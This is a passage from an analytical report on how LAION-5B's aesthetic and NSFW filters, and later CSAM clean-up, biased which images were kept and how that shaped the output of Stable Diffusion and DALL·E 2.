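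Taylor and colleagues don't make that comparison either, so their audit can't separate the raters' taste from the choice of pictures they rated. They mostly rated photographs, and a more varied group might also have preferred a sunlit street to an abstract painting. To test this, people elsewhere would need to rate the same pictures, and a second predictor would need to be trained on their ratings. The closest thing to such a test is a small comparison by Offerman, who found no significant difference between world regions in how much people liked pictures of buildings. Her regional groups were small and uneven, and people may disagree less about buildings than about paintings.

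The audit is more informative about how flat works compare with solid objects, because it covers departments of both kinds from several cultures. Solid objects from every culture score low, including European ones. The claim about western taste therefore rests mainly on the flat works, and the published results don't compare flat works in the same medium across cultures.

### From a threshold of 6.5 to a threshold of 5

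Stable Diffusion 1 used a threshold of 5 for its later training, which gives very different results. The median score is 5.51 for Picasso, 5.22 for Warhol and 5.17 for Dalí, so more than half of each artist's works would pass. Abstract paintings have a median of 4.94, so slightly under half would pass. Only a quarter of LAION's English pairs score 5 or higher, so abstract paintings on WikiArt do considerably better than the average web image.

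Stable Diffusion 2 used a threshold of 4.5, at which most images would pass in 17 of the museum's 19 departments. The exceptions are Ancient West Asian Art, with a median score of 4.41, and Greek and Roman Art. At a threshold of 5, most images would pass in only four departments: European Paintings, Photographs, Drawings and Prints, and the Robert Lehman Collection.

These estimates may overstate how much art on the web would pass, because pictures of the same works there are often smaller or badly lit. Even a threshold of 5 changes the balance between kinds of art, since nearly all of Cortès's works would pass but only half of the abstract ones. Training data filtered at that threshold still includes abstract art and Picasso, though a reader might conclude otherwise from the results at 6.5.

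The differences between captions are probably smaller at a threshold of 5 too, but Taylor and colleagues didn't publish caption results for that threshold. Their comparison also leaves out every image that scored below 4.5, about half of LAION's English pairs, so it can't show whom the most lenient filter removes.

### Comparisons with human ratings

An audit of scores can't show whether people would agree with them. In Offerman's comparison, which covered 20 pictures of buildings, V2's scores accounted for 24% of the variation in people's average ratings. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.49. The best-fitting line was

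average rating = −3.97 + 1.79 × V2's score

so a picture that scored one point higher with V2 received about 1.8 points more from people. V2's scores for these pictures all lay between 4.4 and 6.2, a narrower range than people's ratings. The narrow range does a filter no harm, because a filter depends only on the order of the scores. The weak correlation matters more. With 20 pictures, though, the true value could be much higher or lower.

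Developers of a newer generator found even less agreement. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) tests several aesthetic models on a benchmark of human-annotated images and reports scores of 0.29 and 0.31 for LAION's predictor on two measures, presumably correlations. By comparison, the linear regression by Hentschel and colleagues reached 0.683 on new photographs from the same site as its training data. A drop this large is plausible when a model trained mostly on contest photographs has to score many other kinds of image. But the developers also presented their own scoring model, trained on labels from their own annotators, and a benchmark built to the same standard would favour it.

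The report also shows scores for a few example pictures and concludes that LAION's predictor rates anime and casual snapshots too highly. The high scores for anime are another reason the predictor is poorly suited to photorealism. Two newer models gave their highest scores mostly to black-and-white photographs. One of them was ArtiMuse, which the developers of LLaDA-Image and JoyAI-Image use as a filter. Replacing V2 with a newer predictor may therefore replace one bias with another.

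### Faces

Two studies edited photographs of faces and scored them again to test whether V2 responds to a person's appearance or to something else in the picture. Captions and museum records can't show which.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) used an image model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs of celebrities, producing 16,000 pictures. For most of the models trained on people's choices between generated images, the score rose most consistently with "attractive", with correlations of up to 0.68. LAION's predictor showed no such effect. Its strongest correlations were with blond hair (0.37), a pointy nose (0.35), earrings (0.34), arched eyebrows (0.32) and a moustache (−0.31).

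Mannering and colleagues see no pattern in this list, but four of the five attributes would fit a mild preference for faces that look female, in line with the caption counts. The evidence is thin, because "male" isn't among the five, so its own correlation was weaker than these. The predictor also learned from people's ratings, although the paper treats it as a control that didn't learn from human preferences. The paper is therefore comparing two kinds of human judgement.

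*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) examines how skin colour affects V2's scores. Xu made the skin in 210 real photographs lighter or darker in small steps and left the other pixels unchanged. On average, V2 scored the altered photographs about 0.07 points lower than the originals, whether the skin was lightened or darkened. Making the same change to the rest of the picture instead lowered the score by a similar amount, so V2 seems to respond to the editing more than to the skin colour. A slight preference for lighter skin remained, of about 0.03 points.

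The same test gave a misleading result on 54 AI-made pictures, where V2 appeared to favour darker skin by 0.21 points. The effect in real photographs was in the opposite direction and less than a sixth as large. Mannering and colleagues also used synthetic faces, redrawn by an image model, so their correlations may not hold for real photographs either.

V2 gave lower scores to retouched photographs of real faces, which Xu considers independent support for the claim that V2 measures photorealism. But this result doesn't imply that V2 scores photographs higher than paintings, and V2 didn't score them higher on images from the Metropolitan Museum.

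Editing one feature of an image shows how that feature affects the score, but a filter removes whole images. If photographs of one group are more often dim, cluttered or taken with a cheap phone, the filter will remove a larger share of them, even if skin colour has no effect on the score.

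## What the NSFW detector wrongly removes and what it misses

LAION's accuracy figure for its NSFW detector, 96.1%, doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. Later researchers measured the two separately and found that most of the harmless images the detector flags are pictures of women.

### Harmless pictures of people

Leu and colleagues tested three classifiers on photographs that they treated as safe, so every flag counted as an error. The classifiers were LAION's CLIP head, Stable Diffusion 1.5's safety checker with its 17 concept embeddings, and NSFW-CNN, a conventional network that takes the image itself as input. They flagged an image if the CLIP head's punsafe score or NSFW-CNN's "porn" score was above 0.7. The safety checker has its own threshold.

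The pictures of people came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which was gathered automatically from the web like LAION-5B, and MSCOCO, which consists of photographs labelled with the objects in them. Other researchers had labelled the apparent gender and skin tone of people in part of both collections, and apparent age in GCC. Leu and colleagues used only pictures in which everyone had the same label, which left 11,106 images from GCC and 11,628 from MSCOCO for comparing women and men. The 11,685 photographs without people served as a control.

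The table shows the share of harmless photographs that each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | No people | GCC, all | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's CLIP head | 0.009% | 7.5% | 18.5% | 0.66% | 5.1% | 0.80% |
| Safety checker | 1.1% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 0.61% | 1.2% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |

LAION's head made the fewest mistakes on pictures without people and the most on pictures with people. It flagged nearly one in five harmless GCC pictures of women, a rate 17.9 percentage points higher than for men. Women appear in 36% of these GCC pictures but in about 94% of the ones it flagged.

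Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives a rate of 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on pictures without people, but 10 flags out of 11,685 is 0.09%. It also reports that the CLIP head flagged 834 GCC pictures, while the separate rates for women and men imply about 795. Even if the other 39 all showed men, the rate for men would be only 1.2%, which still leaves a gap between women and men.

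At a threshold of 0.7, the detector keeps 99.3% of GCC's pictures of men and 81.5% of its pictures of women. Women's share falls from 36% to 32%, and a picture of a man is 1.22 times as likely to be kept as a picture of a woman. In CommonPool, the CLIP similarity cut made images of men about 15% more likely to be kept than images of women. If both rates held in the same collection, images of men would be about 1.4 times as likely to pass both filters. Stable Diffusion 2.0 used a threshold of 0.1, which flags at least as many harmless pictures of women as 0.7 and probably many more.

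Some of these flags are correct by the standard of LAION, which trained the detector to treat its "sexy" class as unsafe. A swimwear advert could therefore be correctly flagged by that standard even if Leu and colleagues count it as a false positive. Leu and colleagues mention flagged images with "a more sexually explicit tone", but say that most flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sports, eating or posing for a camera. The mix of pictures in a dataset also matters, since the rate for women was more than three times as high in GCC as in MSCOCO.

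The detector flagged pictures of lighter-skinned people more often than pictures of darker-skinned people, at 8.4% against 1.9% in GCC and 2.4% against 1.2% in MSCOCO. The other two classifiers had gaps in the same direction. Leu and colleagues advise caution because GCC has eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap in GCC. At the rate for lighter skin, the detector would have flagged about 88 of the 1,048 GCC pictures of darker-skinned people, and it flagged 20.

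A different balance of women and men in the two groups could explain some of the gap. It could explain all of it only if women made up about 43% of the lighter-skinned group and 7% of the darker-skinned one. So skin tone itself, or the kind of photograph, probably plays a part too.

The CLIP head flagged 12.3% of GCC pictures of people who appeared to be 15 to 29, 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64, 1.2% of those under 15, and none of the 223 pictures of people over 64. Leu and colleagues write that the CLIP head flagged children more often than any other age group, but in their table this is true of the safety checker (9.1%) and NSFW-CNN (1.1%) instead. They seem to have swapped the names of the two CLIP-based classifiers in the text. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes.

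### Faces matter more than bare skin

Leu and colleagues also mapped the pixels that contributed most to a flag. For the CLIP head they used RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of a picture and recomputes the score. RISE marks a pixel as important if the score tends to be high when the pixel is visible and low when it is covered.

In almost every map for the CLIP head, the important pixels were on a face. In one picture, a man showed much more bare skin than the woman next to him, but the map highlighted the woman's face. Bare skin also seemed to matter, but less than it did for NSFW-CNN, whose maps also highlighted hands and people eating. The classifiers flagged pictures of only a few men, many of whom had feminine or gender-nonconforming traits.

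These maps are examples, and the researchers don't say how often each pattern occurred. They also don't establish which features of a face raise the score. Covering a woman's face removes the clearest sign that the picture shows a woman, so a head that had learned to raise the score for any woman would produce much the same map as one that responded to make-up or facial expression. Either rule could lower the training error if most people in LAION's pornographic examples were women and most people in its neutral examples were not. An experiment like Xu's, which changes only one feature of a photograph, could separate the effect of gender from the effects of clothing, pose and setting.

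Detectors other than LAION's also treat pictures of women and men differently. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that commercial algorithms rated pictures of women as more "racy" than pictures of men. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) tested vision-language models on the same labelled part of GCC. Two of the models were stricter with pictures of men, and two others removed more harmless pictures of women. Models that gave reasons for their decisions weren't consistently fairer.

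Newer classifiers can still treat images of women and men differently, but they don't always disadvantage women. A developer who replaces LAION's detector has to measure this difference again, because both its size and its direction may change.

### Unsafe pictures that pass

Schuhmann and colleagues warned when they released LAION-5B that harmful images might remain even after a user filtered out everything tagged as unsafe. Leu and colleagues didn't measure how many, because they had no reliable labelled set of unsafe images and because downloading and keeping such images raises ethical problems.

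*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested the same three classifiers on 1,000 images of nudity. LAION's head missed 2.7% of them, the safety checker 13.6% and NSFW-CNN 14.7%. LAION's head thus has many false positives but fewer misses, as one would expect from a stricter classifier. Raising its threshold would reduce the false positives but increase the misses.

A second test, on 442 images with more varied unsafe content, is harder to interpret. The paper reports that the head missed 11.0% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the safe ones. Those rates would give an accuracy of about 94% on a balanced set, but the reported accuracy is 76.9%.

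The nudity images came from NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build and test nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of them were known or suspected images of child abuse or other harmful material involving minors. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the collection or a classifier trained on it. Researchers who download unsafe images to measure false negatives may therefore end up with illegal ones.

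An image can be unsafe without being sexual. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator. The researchers used 158 keywords to search for matching pictures, taking real images from LAION-5B and AI-made ones from Lexica, an online gallery. Three of them labelled the results by hand and discarded those they couldn't classify, which left 4,048 unsafe images and 6,098 safe ones.

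They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of unsafe images that a classifier catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 of 1 means the classifier flags no safe images and misses no unsafe ones. The table gives scores for three classifiers: LAION's NSFW detector; Q16, which LAION used for broader offensive content; and GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that was the best overall. A dash marks a category that, according to the researchers, the classifier isn't designed to cover.

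| Kind of image | NSFW detector | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.74 | – | 0.85 |
| Harassment | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Shocking | – | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Violence | – | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Deception | – | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Illegal activity | – | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Hate | – | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Health | – | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Self-harm | – | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Political | – | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Spam | – | – | 0.54 |

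The NSFW detector covers only 2 of the 11 categories, so a developer who filters by punsafe alone is not screening for violence, hate or self-harm. Adding Q16 covers most of the other categories, but not reliably. Q16 missed 31% of hateful images, while GPT-4V missed 14% but wrongly flagged 43% of the safe images in that category. Both passed 58 hateful images, including some with swastika tattoos.

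GPT-4V was also too expensive for web-scale filtering. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes per 1,000 images. At that rate, filtering all of LAION-5B would have cost about $117 million and taken more than 550 years with no parallel requests. Newer models are cheaper and better, but the cost of processing billions of images is still a reason to use a small classifier head.

The low coverage of LAION's head seems to come more from its labels than from CLIP. Qu and colleagues trained 11 linear heads on CLIP embeddings, one for each category, using 80% of their images. On the remaining images, these heads reached an F1 of 0.86, against 0.72 for GPT-4V. On five other collections, however, they averaged 0.75, against 0.83 for GPT-4V, and scored only 0.37 on one of the five. A few thousand labels are enough to extend a filter to violence or hate, but the filter may then work badly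 on images from other sources.

A classifier's F1 score limits how many unsafe images it can have missed. Because precision can't exceed 1, recall, the share of unsafe images caught, must be at least F1 / (2 − F1). LAION's detector had an F1 of 0.783 on sexual images from LAION-5B, so its recall was at least 64% and it missed at most 36% of the unsafe images. The exact figure depends on how many of its errors were false positives.

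The test may overstate how often the detector wrongly removes safe images, because its safe images turned up in searches for unsafe keywords and many of them probably look more suspicious than ordinary web pictures. It may also understate how many unsafe images the detector misses, because the real images came from LAION-5B's CLIP-based search page, which probably misses the same unsafe images as the detector, as in LAION's own informal check. The human labels are uncertain too, since the annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement).

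The detector's F1 on sexual images was 0.783 for real images and 0.678 for AI-made ones. This gap matters more now than when LAION trained the detector, because the web contains far more AI-made images. MultiHeaded, a classifier trained only on AI-made images, had the opposite pattern, with an F1 of 0.692 for real images and 0.815 for AI-made ones. A mismatch between training and test images is therefore a better explanation than AI-made images being harder to classify in general.

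Many of the AI-generated images that passed as safe showed nudity in the style of a painting, or combined several small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features caused the misses, Qu and colleagues turned real unsafe photographs into oil paintings of varying strength and into grids of 4, 9 and 16 cells. After removing versions whose content had changed, they were left with 17 originals and 153 variations. Three classifiers, including LAION's, generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger or the grid finer.

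The effect of the grids isn't surprising, because CLIP ViT-L/14 takes an input of 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves only 56 by 56 for each picture in a four-by-four grid. Whether the detector is wrong to pass painted nudes depends partly on the definition of "unsafe". Qu and colleagues count them as unsafe but acknowledge that this is open to dispute, and a developer who wants the generator to learn from museum art may want them to pass.

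People can also deliberately alter unsafe images so that the detector misses them. Qu and colleagues found that random noise changed the detector's classification of about one in 1,000 images that it had classified correctly. When they instead used a standard method called PGD to calculate the most damaging change of the same size, almost every classification changed. PGD requires access to the classifier. LAION's detector is public, so someone could use PGD to get an unsafe image past the filter and into a training set, although ordinary websites have little reason to try.

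### Hateful captions with harmless pictures

A generator trains on captions as well as images, but punsafe depends only on the image. For *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran 12.8 million captions from the English part of LAION-5B through pysentimiento, a program that estimates whether a text is hateful, aggressive or targeted at particular people. They compared the results with the images' punsafe scores to see which harmful captions a punsafe filter would leave in.

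Among captions whose images scored 0.5 or more, the program rated 6.25% as probably hateful, meaning it gave them a probability above 0.5. For images that scored lower, the figure was 0.24%. Hateful captions are about 26 times as common with flagged images, but far more images are unflagged. At these rates, dropping the flagged images would remove less than half of the captions rated hateful and leave about 5.4 million in the whole English part.

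The correlation between the hate and punsafe scores was only 0.227. Reading through examples, Birhane and colleagues found inoffensive images with extremely abusive captions, including descriptions of sexual violence against women. They recommend filtering text and images together.

The estimate of 5.4 million is uncertain because nobody checked a sample of the captions by hand to see how many were hateful. When a program flags only 0.24% of texts, even a very low false positive rate could account for many of the flags. One caption it rated as 90% likely to be hateful was a political headline about government spending on "illegal immigrants", which some readers would call hateful and others merely partisan. The examples are better evidence than the total. They show that an image filter, however accurate, can't catch this kind of pair, because nothing is wrong with the image.

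### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology, published a study that found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Its chief technologist, David Thiel, searched the dataset without viewing the images (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

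Thiel explained the procedure in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). He started with the images most likely to be illegal, judging by keywords and LAION's safety scores. He sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. He then used the embeddings to find hundreds of thousands of images similar to the confirmed ones, which also had to be checked. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, flagged possible new abuse images.

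LAION's detector therefore helped find the material. According to Thiel, most of the confirmed images had an unsafe score above 0.9. This is partly because he looked there first, but even a lenient threshold would have removed most of what he found. LAION left the choice of threshold to users, and the model card for the first Stable Diffusion doesn't list one.

### Why a safety score can't identify illegal images

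A high punsafe score means an image is probably sexual, but the score doesn't measure whether the person shown is a child, which is what makes these images illegal. Before the release, LAION had also tried to remove illegal images by using CLIP to compare images with a list of keywords. Thiel pointed out that the keyword "underaged" is a legal concept that a model like CLIP hasn't really learned.

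Even a classifier trained specifically to detect abuse images would still have trouble because they are so rare. The later clean-up of LAION-5B removed 2,236 suspect links, or about one in 2.6 million. A classifier that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other images would find 2,214 of the suspect images and miss 22. It would also flag 5.85 million other images, so only about one flag in 2,600 would be right. All three classifiers in Leu's study wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of pictures, both of women and of men.

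Developers can't adjust the threshold for child sexual abuse material by looking at a sample of flagged and unflagged images, as they can for adult pornography, because the law doesn't allow them to search through such material. A small number of misses is also much more serious, since each one is an illegal picture of an abused child that users of the dataset would download.

### What hash matching adds

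Child protection organisations keep lists of abuse images that their experts have already identified. They share these lists as hashes, which are short codes calculated from image files. A developer can calculate the hash of each image in a dataset and compare it with the list without anyone looking at the picture.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, identifies only exact copies of a file, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA's, changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so it can also match altered copies. Neither method uses a model to classify what the image shows.

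Exact matching has practically no accidental false positives. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different codes. Comparing 16.2 million listed hashes with 5.85 billion images makes about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ pairs, so the expected number of chance matches is

9.5 × 10¹⁶ / 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²²

LAION used this method to clean its dataset. It had already calculated hashes for the images in early 2023 to protect users in case anyone replaced the pictures behind the links. LAION (2024) reports the following matches.

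| Source of hashes | Number of hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

At most 1,147 of the links matched the two child protection organisations' lists, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Thiel's much shorter list. He had compiled it by searching LAION-5B itself with tools that can recognise altered copies and suggest new images. Exact matching against the organisations' lists would have missed these links.

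This qualifies Thiel's statement that LAION could have removed all known abuse images while collecting the data, with help from a child safety organisation. LAION would probably have needed perceptual hashes, which take more work because someone has to calculate them from the images. No hash list covers images that experts haven't yet found. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking future datasets with tools such as PhotoDNA or in partnership with child safety organisations.

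### LAION's reply and the cleaned dataset

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023. LAION (2023) said that it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content", had built rigorous filters before the release, and had included only links in its datasets, not images. It invited the Stanford researchers to help improve the filters.

LAION later criticised how Stanford had handled the discovery. It said it had learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner. The complaint about timing is fair, but according to 404 Media, LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such material in public chats as early as 2021.

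The two sides also disagree about the scale. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number might be two to five times what he had found, in part because about 30% of the links he checked were already dead. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. But the bound covers only exact matches to images that were on the lists in July 2024, so the dataset could also have linked to altered copies or to abuse images that nobody had identified. LAION also points out that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead, so users may have been able to download far fewer illegal images.

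In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned dataset of about 5.5 billion pairs. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links to suspected abuse images, anyone with an old copy could have identified those links by comparing the two versions, a danger Thiel had raised in his interview. LAION also removed many millions of other links, so a comparison no longer reveals which ones are suspect.

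It chose most of those other links with the NSFW detector. One version of Re-LAION-5B drops images with a punsafe score above 0.95 if their text also contains suspicious keywords, which removed about 65 million pairs. LAION says it chose 0.95 because no abuse image it matched had scored lower, and most scored above 0.99. But 92 of Thiel's samples appear in LAION's log with scores below 0.95. Hash matching caught those on the lists, but any similar image that wasn't on a list could remain.

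The other version, "research-safe", drops the roughly 176 million pairs that score above 0.45. LAION now applies the same threshold to the datasets it derives from Re-LAION-5B. Since 0.45 is stricter than the 0.7 in Leu's study, the detector would flag at least 18.5% of harmless pictures of women in a collection like GCC. LAION concluded that filters alone "are not reliable enough" to keep abuse images out, and recommends that other developers also obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

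## How filtered data change what the generator produces

An image generator learns to imitate its training data. If a filter removes more pictures of women than of men, a generator trained on the rest should produce fewer women when the prompt doesn't specify gender. A short formula gives the size of this effect for a generator that imitates its data perfectly. Real generators imitate imperfectly, and developers usually change several things at once, so a filter's effect on generated images is much harder to measure than its effect on the data.

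### The selection formula

Let p(x|c) be the share of picture x among all training images with caption c. For the caption "a doctor", most of these images show people in white coats. A generator learns an approximation of p(x|c), so when a user types "a doctor", its pictures show people in white coats about as often as the training images with that caption do.

Let a(x) be the probability that the filter keeps picture x. With a fixed threshold, a(x) is 1 for pictures that pass and 0 for the rest. Filtering multiplies each picture's share by a(x). The results no longer add up to 1, and dividing them by their total corrects this:

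p_new(x|c) = p(x|c) a(x) / Z(c), where Z(c) = Σₓ p(x|c) a(x)

Z(c) is the keep rate for images with caption c.

Adding up the new shares of all the pictures in a group gives the group's share after filtering. If group g starts with a share q(g) and has a keep rate k(g), then

new share of g = q(g) k(g) / Σₕ q(h) k(h)

where the sum runs over all groups. Only the ratios between keep rates matter, so a filter that drops half of every group leaves the shares unchanged.

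This formula gives the fall in women's share, from 36% to 32%, in the web photographs that Leu and colleagues used to test LAION's NSFW detector. At a punsafe threshold of 0.7, the keep rates were 81.5% for women and 99.3% for men:

women's new share = (0.363 × 0.815) / (0.363 × 0.815 + 0.637 × 0.993) = 0.319

With only two groups, the filter multiplies the odds that an image shows a woman by the ratio of women's keep rate to men's, here 0.82. This lowers women's share by at most five percentage points, for example from 50% to 45% or from 10% to 8%.

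Keep rates can also differ between captions. If half of the pictures captioned "a swimmer" show women, and the filter drops 40% of those and none of the pictures of men, women's share for that caption falls to 37.5%. If the filter drops no pictures captioned "a judge", women's share for that caption stays the same. An average keep rate from a mixed collection of photographs may therefore poorly predict how filtering affects the results for a particular prompt.

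Even when the prompt asks for a woman, which fixes the share of women, the filter can change what kind of picture the generator produces. If the filter removes beach photographs more often than office photographs, the generator will show women in offices more often than it would without the filter.

The formula also leaves out the number of examples that remain. A filter that removes 18.5% of the pictures of women gives the generator fewer to learn from, but this probably matters little for such a common subject. Udandarao and colleagues found that performance rises with the logarithm of the number of examples, so losing 18.5% of them lowers performance by only about 9% of the gain from a tenfold increase.

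Leu and colleagues argue that NSFW classifiers could widen the gap between women and men in generated images, but their evidence is about the classifiers, and they didn't train or test a generator.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI created a natural experiment when it loosened its safety filter between two releases a few weeks apart. Stable Diffusion 2.0 used a punsafe threshold of 0.1, and the last part of the training for 2.1 used 0.98. Stability AI said that the stricter filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, while pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. This fits the formula, since removing people raises the share of everything else. With the looser filter, the company reported better anatomy and hands, and "fantastic images of people".

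Stability AI didn't say how many pictures of people the filter removed, but other published figures allow a rough estimate. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran a person detector on 375.7 million images from LAION's older collection and found people large enough to label in 107.5 million (29%). LAION's NSFW detector flags almost no pictures without people, so nearly all the pictures it flags should fall within that 29%. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 2.9% of LAION-5B's English pairs, which would be about a tenth of the pictures with people.

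At a threshold of 0.1, the loss must be larger. DataComp's retrained version of the detector flagged 14.4% of random web images there. By the same reasoning, that would be half of all pictures with people, and removing them would cut people's share of the images from 29% to 17%. The loss for Stable Diffusion 2.0 could be well below half, because the retrained detector may give higher scores than the original. But the loss can't be smaller than at 0.7, the threshold in Leu's audit, where the detector flagged 18.5% of the harmless web photographs of women.

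Even if the filter removed half of the pictures with people, more than 100 million probably remained, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain poor anatomy. It is more likely that the filter removed a particular kind of picture, such as those that show most of the body.

Comparing version 1 with version 2 can't show what the safety filter did, because too much else changed. Version 2 has a new text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into the numbers that guide the generator. The developers also lowered the aesthetic threshold from 5 to 4.5 and trained the model from scratch. Users who had learned to write prompts for the old encoder might have had trouble getting good portraits with the new one even if the training images had been identical.

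Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 are a better comparison, because Stability AI made 2.1 by training 2.0 further and kept the same encoder. The encoder can't explain why pictures of people improved, but the extra training could, as well as the looser filter. Stability AI lists "more data, training, and less restrictive dataset filtering" as the differences. A control would have been a copy of 2.0 trained for the same number of extra steps with the old filter. Without one, the improvement is only moderately good evidence about the filter, especially since Stability AI reported it in announcing its own product.

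In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) tested both models and version 1.4. They wrote prompts in sets of three that differed only in whether they mentioned a person, a woman or a man. In all three models, the picture for "person" was more similar to the one for "man" than to the one for "woman". If the strict filter had made pictures of people of unspecified gender more like pictures of men, this tendency should be strongest in 2.0.

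The table shows how much more similar the neutral pictures were to the "man" pictures than to the "woman" pictures. The researchers compared the pictures' CLIP embeddings and their features from two other image-recognition networks, ResNet and DINO. SSIM compares the structure of the pictures directly. The last row uses prompts about professions and measures whether the same objects appeared.

| Measure | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
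|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| ResNet | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| DINO | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| SSIM | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| Objects, profession prompts | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.033 |

The CLIP and ResNet rows fit the prediction, but in the other three rows the gap is larger in 2.1 than in 2.0. The differences between the models are also small, so the results show no clear effect of loosening the filter. The test could have missed an effect because it measured similarity, not how many women appeared in the images.

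Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, counted the men and women in pictures from four Stable Diffusion models, including version 2.1 but not 2.0. They generated 2,000 pictures with each model, using gender-neutral prompts for 20 occupations, and had face-analysis software label the people as men or women. Men appeared in 77.0% of the pictures from version 1.5 and 77.3% of those from 2.1.

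The formula predicts a larger rise than the one measured. Version 1.5 has no listed safety filter and produced 23% women. Multiplying the odds of a woman by 0.82, the ratio from Leu's photographs, gives 19.7% women, a rise of 3.3 points in the share of men. The measured rise was 0.3 points, with a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points if the pictures are treated as independent. Perhaps the detector seldom flags photographs of people at work, and the ratio for these prompts is therefore closer to 1. The looser filter at the end of 2.1's training, or the new text encoder, could also have cancelled an effect present in 2.0.

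### OpenAI's comparison of two generators

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data. To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. Stable Diffusion's releases only approximate this kind of experiment.

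The filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent content when asked for it, but it also produced fewer women for some prompts. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. Because the two models had the same settings, the filter is by far the most likely cause of any consistent difference between them. But OpenAI gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how large or consistent the difference was.

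OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. They therefore kept "woman" at 0.86 / 0.94 = 0.91 times the rate of "man", a smaller bias toward men than LAION's detector showed in Leu's test.

A ratio of 0.91 is far too close to 1 to explain the pictures of chief executives. If 30% of the unfiltered model's executives were women, the formula predicts about 28% for the filtered model. To bring the share down to 5%, the filter would have had to keep pictures of male executives about eight times as often as pictures of female ones. It would then have removed at least 88% of the female executives, which seems unlikely for a filter meant to remove sex and violence.

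The caption counts may be misleading because they cover only pictures whose captions mention gender. A prompt like "a ceo" depends mainly on pictures whose captions don't mention it, and the filter may have treated those differently. Generators can also exaggerate differences in their data. Developers usually run them with guidance, a setting that makes pictures match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, so a group that is a majority in the data can make up nearly all of the output. Guidance would have affected the unfiltered model too, so it doesn't fully explain the gap between the two models. The retrained comparison is good evidence that filtering can change who appears in the pictures, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

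OpenAI suggests two reasons why its filters removed more images of women. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of them. The classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI had set them to catch nearly everything unsafe, even if that meant many false positives. They removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't violate the company's content policy.

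The DALL·E 2 classifiers probably worked in much the same way as LAION's detector, though it isn't certain that they used CLIP embeddings. In its account, OpenAI mentions CLIP only for the correction it applied afterwards. But it also writes that it reused its approach to filtering GLIDE's data, and for the public version of GLIDE it had fitted small classifiers to CLIP embeddings.

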